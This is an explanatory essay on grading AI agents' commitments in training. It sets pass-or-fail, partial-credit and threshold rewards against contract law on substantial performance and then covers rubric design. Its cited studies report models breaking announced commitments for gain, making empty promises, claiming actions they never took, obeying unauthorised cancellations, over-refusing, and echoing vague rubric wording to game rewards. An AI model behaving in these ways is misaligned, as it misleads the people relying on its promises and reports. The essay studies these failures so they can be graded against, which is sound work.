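# Grading whether an AI agent kept a commitment: pass-or-fail, partial credit and substantial performance

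## The commitment, the grade and the reward

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files and running code. Agents make promises as they work. For example, an agent might tell a colleague that it will book a room once the agenda is final, or tell a customer that the data will be in the new system by Friday. A person or another program later has to decide whether the agent kept its promise. When developers train the agent on that decision, the way it was made also affects how the agent treats its next promise.

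A promise is easy to grade when the agent kept it in full or ignored it altogether. It is harder to grade when the agent did most of the work but left something out. A grader can call such a promise broken, call it kept, or give partial credit, and agents trained on these different grades may learn quite different things. Contract lawyers deal with the same problem under the doctrine of substantial performance, which allows a promisor who has done nearly everything to claim the price less a deduction for the rest.

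### What a commitment consists of

Researchers who study systems of several interacting agents have long worked with a formal definition. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a group whose norms settle disputes between them, and a condition that satisfies the commitment once it comes about. He left time out for simplicity. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, put it back, and their version has six elements:

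- the debtor, who owes something (in what follows, the agent);
- the creditor, the person or system to whom the agent owes it;
- the action that the agent has undertaken;
- the condition that must hold before the action falls due;
- the time window for the action;
- the release, which frees the agent from the commitment.

The creditor belongs in the definition because a promise binds the agent to a particular person. Everyone has a duty not to harm everyone else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises points out, but a promisor owes the promised act only to the person who received the promise.

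So only some people can cancel the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives that power to the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. A manager does not have it merely by outranking the creditor. The researchers tested six language models in a scripted office chat where the assistant promised a colleague to do something once a condition held, and someone later cancelled the request. With no policy in the instructions, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, went ahead in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled. A larger one, gpt-6.1-sol, made the opposite mistake and dropped the promise in 83% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. A grader that checked only whether the agent did the promised task would mark Qwen3.5-9B's error as a success.

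Singh treats release as distinct from both success and failure, so a released commitment should be left out of the grading rather than given full marks or zero. He also insists that whether a commitment is satisfied depends on facts in the world, not on the debtor's opinion. In his example, promising to make the sky green is different from promising to make it look green to the creditor. Likewise, an agent that promised to move records hasn't kept its commitment just because it believes it moved them.

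### Why a promise can outlive the episode

Developers train agents in episodes. An episode is one run of the agent, such as a game or a conversation with its tool calls, after which the training program computes a reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, sets out the standard theory, in which each episode ends in a reset and the next one begins independently of how the last one ended.

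A promise does not fit that scheme well. The agent makes it in one conversation, and the work falls due days later in another, when the first may already have been rewarded. Something has to preserve the promise across the reset. (Some agents make promises with no means of preserving them or acting on them later. Tang and colleagues call these promises empty, and they raise a separate problem.) *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a written record for commitments between agents. The record lists the two parties, the outcome, when the duty becomes active, what counts as completion, the permitted scope and resources, and the timing. A grader in a later episode needs much the same information to judge the work against.

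### A promise to move some records

Suppose an agent promises a customer that by Friday it will move the customer's records to a new system, check every moved record against the original, update the user guide and notify the staff. The customer attaches no condition and never releases the agent from the promise. The agent makes the promise in one episode and is due to do the work in a later one, where it also has its own task that earns reward. Each of the four parts of the promise has a weight, which is its share of a full score of 100, and a forgone reward, which is the reward the agent gives up on its own task by doing that part.

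| Part | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move the records to the new system | 50 | 15 |
| Check every moved record against the original | 20 | 30 |
| Update the user guide | 15 | 5 |
| Notify the staff | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 52 |

Weights and costs are in the same unit. A full score brings 100 points of reward, and the whole job costs 52 points. On Friday the agent has done everything except the check. By skipping it, the agent has given up 22 points of reward on its own task and saved 30 points of cost.

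The agent has to give something up to keep its commitment because a promise that is easy to keep tests very little. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had frontier models publicly announce a move in games with fixed payoffs and then choose what to play. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In games with two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the chances to gain individually by breaking their word. These rates may not carry over to an office agent, whose work has much less clearly defined payoffs, but the 30 points create the same kind of temptation.

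### Verdict, degree and reward

People use "grade" for three outputs that are better kept separate. A verdict says whether the agent kept the promise, yes or no. A degree is how much of the promised work it did, here 80 of 100 by weight. A reward is the number that training is then meant to increase.

Formal systems for commitments mostly assign each commitment a status, such as discharged or violated, rather than a degree of fulfilment. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a merchant whose price quote creates a commitment to ship. If the customer pays within ten units of time, the merchant must ship within five units of the payment. Shipping in time discharges the commitment, and failing to do so violates it. If the customer does not pay in time, the commitment expires without being violated. There is no state for partial shipment, such as four boxes out of five.

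Nguyen and colleagues use both a verdict and a degree. In their records, a commitment ends as discharged or violated, unless it is cancelled or released, and the delegating agent uses this verdict to decide whether to look for a replacement. To compare their method with others, they report a score called Fulfillment, the average completion on a benchmark of agent tasks. They don't use either the verdict or the score as a reward, because they train nothing.

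Before any of the three outputs comes the finding of fact for each part: done or not done. An agent's own report is only evidence for it. In the protocol of Nguyen and colleagues the delegating agent checks a submitted outcome against the agreed completion criterion before it closes the commitment. That precaution is a reasonable one. When Tang and colleagues gave four open-weight models no tools at all and asked them for reminders, follow-ups and the like, 8.7% of the replies claimed an action that had never happened. (A frontier model made no such claim in 5,860 replies, though the same model also served as the judge.)

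The designer of the training chooses the reward for the behaviour it will produce, so the reward need not equal the degree or follow from the verdict in any fixed way. A designer may agree that the agent did 80% of the work and still give no reward for it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a well-known warning that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and lose the game. The warning also applies to rewards for parts of a promise, but less strongly, because a customer whose records were migrated but not checked has received something, while captured pieces are worth nothing to someone who wanted a win.

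### How training turns a reward into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue, the model makes several attempts at the same task, which differ because it chooses its words and actions partly at random. A grader gives each attempt a reward. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. An attempt that did exactly as well as expected leaves the model unchanged (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

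The quantity that drives the adjustment is the advantage. In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) it is simply the reward of one attempt minus the average of its group. *CoRPO* (2025) writes it, without the rescaling that many versions add, as

A(yᵢ) = R(yᵢ) − (R(y₁) + … + R(y_G)) / G

where yᵢ is one attempt, R its reward and G the number of attempts in the group.

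Suppose four attempts at a promise earn 100, 80, 50 and 50, leaving costs aside. The average is 70, so the advantages are +30, +10, −20 and −20, and the attempt that earned 80 becomes more probable. If the model improves and the four attempts earn 100, 100, 100 and 80, the average is 95, so the attempt that earned 80 has an advantage of −15 and becomes less probable. If all four earn 80, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The effect of a mark therefore depends on the other marks in its group. *CoRPO* criticises the method mainly for this, because it compares attempts with each other and has no fixed standard of correctness.

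Subtracting the average does not itself penalize or reward an attempt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected direction of learning. The reward determines that direction, and in the setting above it is a single number per attempt, with no explanation attached. If a missing check and a missing staff notice lead to the same reward, the training program cannot treat them differently.

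In *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on such training, the rewards come from programs that run a unit test or check for an exact match with a known answer. Few promises come with a unit test, but a second language model can grade the others against a list of criteria, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That paper trained a model on medical and scientific questions, not on promises, with 16 attempts and between 7 and 20 criteria per question.

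### Three scoring rules

Number the parts of a promise from 1 to n. Let wᵢ be the weight of part i, with all weights above zero and a sum of 100, and let sᵢ be the grader's finding: 1 if the agent did the part, 0 if it did not. The degree of performance is then

D = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and each basic rule turns the findings into a score S.

Pass-or-fail grading: S = 100 if every sᵢ = 1, and otherwise S = 0.

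Partial credit: S = D.

Under threshold grading, S = 100 if D ≥ t and S = 0 otherwise. The designer sets the threshold t in advance.

For the migration, D = 50 + 0 + 15 + 15 = 80. Pass-or-fail grading gives 0 and partial credit gives 80. Threshold grading gives 100 with the bar at 80 and 0 with the bar at 85. The same facts therefore produce scores ranging from 0 to 100. An agent's choice under each rule would also depend on the costs it has to bear.

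The rules are equivalent in some cases. A threshold of 100 is the same as pass-or-fail grading, and so is partial credit for a promise with only one part. Gunjal and colleagues divide the weighted findings by the total weight so that long and short lists of criteria yield comparable rewards. They note that with a single criterion, their formula reduces to the right-or-wrong reward familiar from mathematics and coding.

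They also tried a version without a formula, in which the judge read the whole list and returned one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall on their medical and scientific tests. They grant that the fixed weighted sum is easier to interpret. That advantage seems large for a promise, because a creditor who hears only "8 out of 10" doesn't learn that nobody checked the records.

### Was the promise kept?

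Taken literally, the agent did not keep its commitment. It undertook to do four things by Friday and did three, so the condition for satisfying the commitment was never met, and under King and colleagues' scheme the commitment is violated.

Philosophers of promising have reasons to distrust the literal reading. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind describe a woman who promises a friend to be outside the pub at eight for a drink, arrives at eight and leaves a minute later. She has wronged him even though she did what she said. Another woman promises to wear a red jacket so that a friend can spot her in a crowd, but wears an equally conspicuous yellow one and lets him know in time. He has no complaint. Riedener and Schwind explain that a promise has a point, which is a reason for the act that the promisor communicates and that concerns the other person's good. On their account,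 the promisor must either do the promised thing in a way that serves this point or do something else that clearly serves it at least as well.

If the migration was meant to give the customer reliable records, moving them unchecked looks rather like the minute outside the pub. If the old system was about to shut down and the customer needed everybody working in the new one by Friday, the agent has delivered most of what mattered. Even then, the agent owes the customer something. Riedener and Schwind hold that breaking a promise leaves a second-best duty whenever the reason for the promise survives the breach, and the customer presumably still wants the records checked on Monday.

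It is also possible that every record arrived intact. The check would then have found no errors, and its absence may not have harmed the customer. But neither the customer nor the grader can know that until someone compares the records with the originals.

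## How contract law judges a promise performed in part

Suppose the customer had hired a human contractor for the same four jobs, and on Friday found the records moved but unchecked. A judge would first ask whether the failure was serious enough to free the customer from paying. If it wasn't, the judge would ask how much he could deduct from the price.

Whether the contractor broke the contract is a separate question, and usually an easy one. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of American contract law, anything short of full performance is a breach, even when nobody was at fault. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a teaching collection, reprints the relevant sections with their official comments. In one illustration, a builder finishes a $50,000 house but gets some kitchen fixtures wrong by an oversight that would cost $100 to fix. He has broken the contract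 but can still expect nearly all of his money.

### A sailor's wages

In *Cutter v Powell* (1795), the Court of King's Bench awarded nothing to the widow of a sailor who died partway through a voyage. In July 1793 the master of the *Governor Parry*, a ship about to leave Jamaica, had given Cutter a note promising him thirty guineas ten days after the ship reached Liverpool, "provided he proceeds, continues and does his duty as second mate" on the way. The ship sailed on 2 August, Cutter died on 20 September, and the ship arrived on 9 October. His widow sued for wages in proportion to the part of the voyage he had worked, which was about 72% of the days.

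Lawyers call an agreement like Cutter's an entire contract. *Entire Contracts and the Rule in Cutter v Powell* (2019), a law-reform report, quotes a textbook definition under which one side must perform completely before the other side becomes liable at all. Cutter had not completed the voyage, so the master owed him nothing. One of the judges, Ashhurst, accepted that Cutter was not to blame, but this did not change the result.

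The size of the promised payment helps to explain the decision. A second mate hired by the month earned £4, and the voyage usually took about two months, so ordinary wages would have been about £8. Cutter was promised thirty guineas, nearly four times as much. Lord Kenyon, the Chief Justice, concluded that Cutter had agreed to take the larger sum if he finished and nothing if he did not, which he called "a kind of insurance". The judges were less certain than the case's later fame suggests. Kenyon said he would change his mind if merchants generally understood such notes differently, and another judge thought Cutter's widow might have won by proving a custom of proportionate pay.

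The terms of the note amount to pass-or-fail grading, with a premium included in the thirty guineas for the risk Cutter accepted. An agent in training bears the same risk under pass-or-fail grading but gets no premium, because the full score for the migration is 100 under every scoring rule.

### The pipe in Kent's house

A century later, American courts had become more generous to people who nearly finished. The best-known example is *Jacob and Youngs v. Kent* (1921). Jacob & Youngs, a building firm, built a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. The firm stopped work in June 1914 and Kent moved in, still owing $3,483.46.

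The specifications called for wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture". In March 1915 Kent learned that some of the pipe came from other factories, and his architect told the firm to redo the plumbing. By then most of the pipe was inside the walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing parts of a finished house. The firm left the pipe in place and asked the architect for the certificate that would release the final payment. The architect refused, and the firm sued.

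A subcontractor had been careless, but nobody had acted fraudulently. Reading pipe differed from the other brands only in the maker's name, stamped on it every six or seven feet, and Kent's own architect had missed the difference when he inspected the pipe on arrival. The builders offered evidence that the other brands matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost, but the trial judge excluded it and directed a verdict for Kent. An appeal court ordered a new trial. The New York Court of Appeals went further and gave judgment for the builders by four votes to three.

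Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, acknowledged that the firm had not done its full duty, since courts never accept less than full performance as satisfying a contract. But where an omission is "both trivial and innocent", the builder may have to pay only for the damage it caused and still be owed the price. Cardozo wrote that to decide whether the builder should lose the price, a court must weigh the purpose of the term, the desire behind it, the builder's excuse for departing from it, and the cruelty of holding him to the exact terms.

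He refused to turn this into a formula, but he did set some limits. A change is too much if it frustrates the purpose of the contract in any real way, and a builder has no general licence to install whatever he considers just as good. The same substitution might matter in a work of art but not in plumbing. The two sides can also make payment depend on every term, if the contract says so clearly.

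The court still had to decide how much to deduct. The usual measure is the cost of putting the work right, because the owner is entitled to enough money to finish the job. When that cost is grossly out of proportion to the good the repair would do, the owner gets only the difference in value between what the builder promised and what he delivered. Cardozo gave the example of a foundation that should have been Vermont granite but, through a subcontractor's blunder, was built partly of New Hampshire granite of the same quality. The owner cannot charge the builder for a new foundation. In Kent's case the difference in value was "either nominal or nothing", so he owed the balance.

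The two measures also give different results for the unchecked records. The cost of putting things right is the cost of comparing every record with its original, while the difference in value may be zero. Experts could compare the two brands of pipe without opening Kent's walls, but a grader would have to do the missing check to find the difference in value here.

Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the firm's neglect so gross that it amounted to intention. By his account, the house needed between 2,000 and 2,500 feet of pipe. When the first 1,000 feet or so arrived, the firm's superintendent pointed out the specification to the subcontractor's foreman, and together they confirmed that this pipe was Reading. After that, the foreman ordered pipe by the foot without naming a maker, and nobody checked what arrived. When the subcontractor later uncovered about 900 feet in the basement, cellar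 and attic, all but 70 feet was from other makers.

He also put the burden of proof on the builders. They knew where they had bought the pipe, so they should have shown how much of it was Reading pipe and what it would cost to replace the rest where they could reach it. In his view, Kent was entitled to the Reading pipe he had ordered, even if he wanted it on a whim. McLaughlin quoted an older New York case, *Smith v. Brady*, in which the court said that an owner who orders a plain Doric column need not accept a costlier Corinthian one, and that paying the builder anyway would encourage people to break their contracts.

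A grader can adopt McLaughlin's rule about proof without his result. The agent, like the builders, is usually best placed to record what it did, so a grader could treat a part as missing until it finds evidence that the agent did it.

Kent asked the court to rehear the case because the contract also required the builders to replace defective work. Counsel Stack's *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921) reproduces the court's short refusal, which the three dissenters joined. The judges treated the promise to replace bad pipe like the promise to install good pipe. Under either promise, the owner can claim damages for a trivial and innocent defect but cannot withhold the price. A customer who adds "and redo anything that's wrong" to a request therefore still can't refuse to pay over every small defect.

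### Percentage and purpose

The English case *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952) shows where the line for substantial performance might fall. A decorator agreed to furnish a flat for £750. A bookcase and a wardrobe had faults that would cost £55 to fix, about 7% of the price, and the customer refused to pay the last £350. The Court of Appeal made him pay it, less the £55. Lord Justice Denning said that only a breach going "to the root of the contract" excuses the customer from paying, for instance when the contractor walks away with the work half done. Lord Justice Somervell thought the case was close to the border, though.

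In *Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972), by contrast, the Court of Appeal found no substantial performance. Mr Bolton installed central heating for £560, but the house stayed too cold, the system gave off fumes, and he refused to correct it. Repairs would have cost £174, about 31% of the price. The first judge allowed Bolton's claim less the £174, according to isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva*, but the Court of Appeal gave him nothing.

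The decorator lost only the cost of repairing his defects, but Bolton lost the whole £560. Mahadeva kept a heating system that would have cost £174 to fix. In 1983 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, criticised this outcome because it thought that someone who receives a benefit should pay for it unless the contract provides otherwise. One of its members, Brian Davenport, dissented.

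The harsh result has an advantage, because a householder who can withhold the full price has a strong means of getting the installer to come back. Bolton had refused to, and he would have had less reason to return if only £174 had been at stake. American courts sometimes take the course that the Law Commission preferred, under which a builder who has not performed substantially cannot claim the price but may have a claim in restitution for the benefit he conferred.

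Lord Justice Sachs said the work in *Bolton* was shoddy, but he decided the case on its "general ineffectiveness" for its "primary purpose". The heating system failed as heating because it left the house cold and filled it with fumes, while the flat in *Hoenig* was still usable as a furnished flat. The two cases therefore don't establish a rule that a defect of 7% is tolerable and one of 31% is not.

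The official comments in Open Casebook likewise reject any simple rule based on the ratio of loss to price, and the illustrations there bear them out:

| What the promisor did | Share missing | What he could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Built a $250,000 supermarket without a $300 cover for a compressor | 0.1% | The unpaid balance, less damages |
| Furnished the flat in *Hoenig* with two faulty pieces | 7% | The unpaid balance, less £55 |
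| Could load only 240 of 300 promised crates of onions on the one ship available | 20% | Nothing |
| Installed the heating in *Bolton* | 31% | Nothing |
| Put up eight of ten separate motel signs | 31% | $1,100 of $1,600 a year |
| Put up eight of ten signs that formed a series | 31% | Nothing under the contract |

The last two rows describe the same eight signs at the same prices. In the first row, each sign advertises the motel well enough on its own, but in the second the signs count down the miles to the motel, so the missing signs spoil the others. The Restatement applies a separate rule to the signs, for contracts that divide into matching pieces of work and price, but the reasoning is the same as in *Bolton*. A customer who gets a fraction of the work should pay that fraction of the price only if the work he received is worth roughly that fraction to him.

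The migration agent left out work worth 20 of 100 points, as large a share as the missing onions. We can't tell from that share alone whether the customer would have to pay.

### The five circumstances in section 241

Section 241 of the Restatement lists five circumstances that bear on whether a failure is material, meaning serious enough to free the other side from performing. The same five determine whether a performance was substantial, because a performance with defects is substantial when the defects are not material. The list was written for courts, and some of the circumstances are much more useful than others for grading AI agents.

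Courts look first at how much of the benefit the injured party reasonably expected will be lost. A grader can read the request and the promise and find out which parts the agent did. The customer's purpose is harder to determine, because it appears in the conversation only if he mentioned it. If he wrote that he would be sending invoices from the new system on Monday, the missing check threatens most of what he wanted. A grader can also look at what the customer did afterwards. Kent, for example, had the plumbing for about nine months before he complained about it.

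The next factor is whether compensation can make up for the loss. In court, this depends partly on whether the injured party can prove how much he lost. An agent has no money to pay damages, though its operator may. For a grader, the practical equivalent is whether someone else can supply the missing part, and at what cost. The supermarket owner could hire another builder to make the compressor cover for $300. The customer with the unchecked records can have someone check them next week if the originals still exist, and a grader with access to the old system can see whether they do.

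Forfeiture, the third circumstance, fits badly. It means what the promisor loses if the court treats his failure as material. A builder cannot take his work back once it stands on someone else's land, so courts hesitate to deny him the price, especially when he failed late and after much work. A trained model has no wages to lose. Its reward is a number in a training program, and withholding that number does not let the customer keep work for free. A grader that copied this factor would be more lenient towards agents that failed late, in order to prevent a loss that nobody suffers. (An operator who sells the agent's work may lose a fee, but that is a reason to adjust the bill, and the grade can stay as it is.)

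This gap matters because Cardozo was lenient mainly to avoid forfeiture. The argument for giving an agent partial credit therefore has to rest on something else, such as the value of what the customer received or the behaviour the credit will encourage.

The fourth factor is the likelihood that the promisor will cure, or put right, the failure. Courts consider his assurances, his ability to finish, and his record on other contracts with the same person. A grader can find out whether the agent told the customer about the missing check, scheduled it, and still has access to both systems. The grader should give no weight to an assurance from an agent that cannot remember it or act on it later, like the empty commitments that Tang and colleagues studied.

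Courts have to predict whether the party in breach will cure it, because the injured party needs to know now whether to keep performing his own side of the bargain. A grader can often wait to see whether the agent does. Waiting is safer in training, since an agent rewarded for assurances would probably learn to give more of them. If the training program has to compute the reward before the time for cure runs out, the grader should at least look for scheduled work and disregard the tone of the agent's message.

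The last circumstance is whether the promisor acted in good faith. A log of tool calls can show whether the agent tried to run the check and failed or never started it, and the agent's closing message shows whether it admitted that the check was not completed. Courts treat a wilful breach more harshly, but bad faith alone does not decide the outcome. The supermarket builder in the table left out the compressor cover because he was angry about an unrelated dispute, yet under the Restatement he can still recover his $40,000 balance, less damages.

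The Restatement doesn't assign weights to the five circumstances, so two graders could agree on every one and still disagree about whether the failure was material. This is a drawback when a program requires a final number.

### Express conditions, perfect tender and cure

Nearly finishing is not enough in some contracts, most importantly those in which the parties themselves have made an event a condition of the deal. In *Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim* (1995), another New York case, for example, a firm wanted to sublet a floor of an office building. Under its written agreement with the prospective tenant, there would be no sublease "unless and until" the firm delivered the landlord's written consent to some building work by a deadline. On the last day, the firm's lawyer telephoned to report that the landlord had agreed, but the written consent arrived 23 days late.

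A jury found that the firm had substantially performed and awarded it $1.2 million, but the Court of Appeals overturned the award. It held that substantial performance is enough for conditions that courts read into a contract for the sake of fairness, but that the parties must perform their own express conditions exactly. The judges distinguished Kent's case partly because his builders had given him a house, while this firm had given the other side no benefit and forfeited nothing.

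When the wording is doubtful, courts prefer to read it as an ordinary promise rather than such a condition, particularly if a condition would risk a forfeiture. They may excuse even a clear condition if enforcing it would cause a disproportionate forfeiture and the condition was not a material part of the bargain. In the Restatement's variation on Kent's house, each payment is due only "on condition that" all the pipe is Reading pipe, but a court may still let the builder recover.

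A customer can impose a condition on an agent in the same way, for example by writing, "If you can't check the records, leave them in the old system." An agent that accepts those terms and then moves the records unchecked has failed outright, and its work on the user guide does not change that. But the condition needs to be that clear. A long list of requirements in a stern tone does not make every item a condition of the rest.

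The law is strict about sales of goods even when the contract has no express condition. Under the perfect tender rule of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American commercial law, a buyer may reject goods that "fail in any respect" to match the contract, accept them all, or keep some units and send back the rest. The rule is strict partly because a seller can usually take back rejected goods and resell them, which a builder cannot do with a house.

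An agent's work can resemble either goods or a house in this respect. A customer can throw away a bad draft of a report and lose only time. Once his staff have started using a migrated database, the migration is much harder to reverse, so he needs a grader that reports what he received as well as whether it was perfect.

The Code softens the perfect tender rule in several ways. In some cases the seller may cure a defect even after the time for delivery has passed. A buyer who has accepted the goods can revoke his acceptance only if the defect substantially impairs their value to him. When the goods come in instalments, the buyer can cancel the whole contract over one bad delivery only if it substantially impairs the value of the whole.

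Outside the sale of goods, too, the promisor usually has some time to cure a breach. Under the Restatement, a material failure at first only suspends the other side's duties, to induce the promisor to finish, and it ends them once it is too late to cure. How long he has depends on the harm the delay does and on whether waiting would stop the injured party from making other arrangements. A seller of land who offers the deed a day late has normally cured his breach, but a seller of listed shares who is a day late has not, because the price moves. A "time is of the essence" clause in a printed form does not change the result for the land if the date has no real importance.

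A promisor who cures in time is still liable for the delay. The same rule would suit an agent that finishes its check late, on Monday. A small deduction for lateness is fair if nobody used the records over the weekend, because the agent has corrected its failure. But if staff sent out invoices from wrong records on Saturday, the agent will find the errors too late to stop them.

### Settling a dispute and training an agent

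Courts decide what one person owes another for finished work. Kent's house was as good as the one he ordered, so it was fair for him to pay in full. A training program, by contrast, uses rewards to change what the agent does next. If the agent earns the same reward whether it installs the right pipe or the wrong one, training does not favour the attempts in which it checked the brand. After many such jobs, there is no reason to expect the agent to check the brand, even when the brand matters.

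McLaughlin's warning about encouraging broken engagements therefore carries more weight in training than it did in New York in 1921. A builder who read Cardozo's opinion still had a reputation to protect and would have wanted to avoid a seven-year wait for his final payment. An agent in training may have no comparable reason to be careful unless the designer builds one into the reward.

Deducting only enough to compensate for the customer's loss can also be too little, because the agent's incentive to skip work depends on how much it saves. In the migration, the missing check has a weight of 20 points, but skipping it saved the agent the equivalent of 30. Deducting only 20 leaves the agent better off than if it had done the check.

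Cardozo admitted that his test left the lines between serious and trivial failures "wavering and blurred", but he thought fairness justified the uncertainty. Courts can tolerate it partly because judges give reasons, which lawyers can consult in later cases. The training method described earlier gives the agent a single number without reasons. If two graders apply a vague standard differently, two identical attempts earn different rewards. Allowing a fixed percentage of the work to be left out would remove this inconsistency, but an agent trained against that standard could learn to leave out exactly that much.

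A grader can still ask the courts' questions in the same order, first whether the missing part defeated the purpose of the promise, and only then how much credit to deduct. But a court can wait until there is a dispute to decide which parts were essential, while the designer of a training run should decide before the first attempt.

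## Splitting a commitment into parts that can be graded

Before the first attempt, a designer can settle which parts of a promise are essential by writing a grading sheet. The designer first checks that the agent could have kept the promise and whether anyone has validly released the agent from it or changed it, then lists the parts on the sheet, marks the essential ones, and gives each part a weight.

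### Could the agent have kept the promise?

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way of running again until the user writes to it. Its promise is then empty in the sense of Tang and colleagues, who distinguish three causes:

- The agent lacks the capability, for example because it promises to email a summary and has no email tool.
- The time comes when the agent is not running, and it has no scheduler to start it.
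- The act belongs to a third party whom the agent cannot assign to it, as in "a colleague will call you back".

The study tested four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar later actions, in five setups. The first setup had no tools. The second had a few tools that don't help with acting later, such as a clock and a calculator. Each of the other three added one tool that does help: a scheduler, a memory, or a ticket system for reaching human staff.

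When the models had no tools and their instructions didn't say what they could do later, they failed in 45.9% of responses. Most failures were empty promises, and the rest were claims to have already done something. With a scheduler, the rate fell to 14.8%, but the models still made some promises that they could have scheduled and didn't. A frontier model, gpt-6.1-sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools, mostly because it declined openly.

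The 45.9% is probably somewhat too high. Two people who labelled a sample of responses agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The automatic checker agreed with them less (0.70), and its typical mistake was to call a reply empty when the people saw a refusal or a question. After allowing for all such false alarms, the rate is still at least 31.5%. Also, about half of the requests came from templates, and these produced more failures than the requests taken from voice-assistant commands.

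A grader should mark down an empty promise in the episode where the agent makes it, because the agent's setup already shows that it can't keep the promise. That episode is also where the agent could have declined or offered something it could do. When the promise falls due, every attempt fails, so all the advantages are zero and training doesn't improve the agent. By then the customer has also lost days in which he could have made other arrangements.

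If a grader penalizes only empty promises, an agent can avoid the penalty by refusing everything. When Tang and colleagues instructed their models to schedule a later action or say plainly that they couldn't, failures in the scheduler setup fell by 4.4 percentage points, but refusals of requests that the models could have met rose by 8.8 points. They didn't train the models, but training with only this penalty would probably also make an agent refuse more. The grader should therefore also penalize a refusal when the agent had the means to help.

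For the migration, the agent needs access to both systems, a way to edit the guide and message staff, and something to start it before Friday. If it has everything except a messaging tool, one of its four undertakings is empty, because the agent has no way to carry it out. The grader should penalize that undertaking immediately and leave it out of Friday's grading, so that the agent isn't penalized twice for one mistake. A part that was possible on the day of the promise and became impossible later is still graded on Friday.

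### Has anyone released or changed the promise?

Other people may write to the agent between the promise and Friday. Wei and colleagues worked out what each kind of message can do, and tested their models on it in 1,440 scripted episodes. Applied to the migration, their rules come to this:

| Later message | What the grader does |
|---|---|
| The customer writes, "Skip the check." | Removes the check from the sheet |
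| His manager writes, "Skip the check." | Keeps it, unless the operator's policy gives managers this power |
| A colleague writes, "He told me he doesn't need the check." | Keeps it, unless the customer really said so |
| A colleague writes, "The old system is gone, so you can't check." | Finds out whether that is true |
| The customer cancels the check, and a colleague writes, "Do it after all." | Leaves it off the sheet |

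The same work can therefore earn different scores, depending on who drops a part. If the customer drops the check, the remaining weights add up to 80, and an agent that does the other three parts scores 80 out of 80, or 100 after rescaling. If his manager drops it without authority, the agent scores 80 out of 100. A new demand from the customer adds a part only if the agent agrees to it.

Agents handle these messages badly. After the creditor had cancelled, five of the six models that Wei and colleagues tested still obeyed a colleague's "go ahead after all" in 67% to 100% of runs when the instructions contained no policy.

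A grader can't safely rely on the agent's own notes either. Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a ledger in which to record their promises and any changes. Without a policy on who may cancel a promise, the models recorded a message from someone with no authority as a valid release in 42% to 85% of runs. Adding a one-paragraph policy helped a great deal in some cases. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

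A grader should therefore reconstruct the state of the promise from the messages themselves and note who made each change. Recording only the creditor's name is not enough. When Wei and colleagues gave the models a note that named the creditor but left out whether the promise still stood, three models carried out cancelled promises more often than they had without the note.

### Listing the parts

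Each part should be something the agent could leave out, and the grader could check, independently of the other parts. Each promise needs its own list of parts. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer was concise, trained models less well than lists written for each question, because the fixed list missed what the particular question required.

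A language model can draft the list if it has something reliable to work from. On a test of medical conversations, models trained on machine-written lists scored 35.9% when the model that wrote the lists had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. Models trained on lists written by people scored 34.8%. For a promise, the closest equivalent to a reference answer is the exchange in which the customer made the request and the agent accepted it.

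The wording has to be specific enough for two graders to reach the same finding. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a system that began with the criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" and ended with "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". They also warn that a model can learn to repeat the words of a vague criterion without doing what it requires. An agent graded on whether its check was "thorough" might learn to write that it had checked thoroughly. A better sheet for the migration would be:

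| Part | Done if | Weight | Essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the records | Every record from the old system is in the new one | 50 | Yes |
| Check the records | A log shows a comparison of every moved record with its original | 20 | Depends on the customer's plans |
| Update the guide | The instructions match the new system | 15 | No |
| Notify the staff | Everyone on the staff list received a message about the move | 15 | No |

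If the first two parts were merged into "move and check the records", the grader would have no correct finding for an agent that did only one of them. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that some automatic measures of quality encourage this mistake. When they merged criteria in 60 expert-written lists, the average relevance of the criteria rose, because a compound criterion covers more of the task. A program that writes lists to raise that average will therefore tend to produce compound criteria.

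A part is essential if its absence would defeat the purpose of the promise, which is roughly the test for a material breach. The customer is the best person to ask. If he cannot be asked, the designer can put the question to a panel and use a formula that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe published in 1975, and that Aich and colleagues apply to grading lists:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

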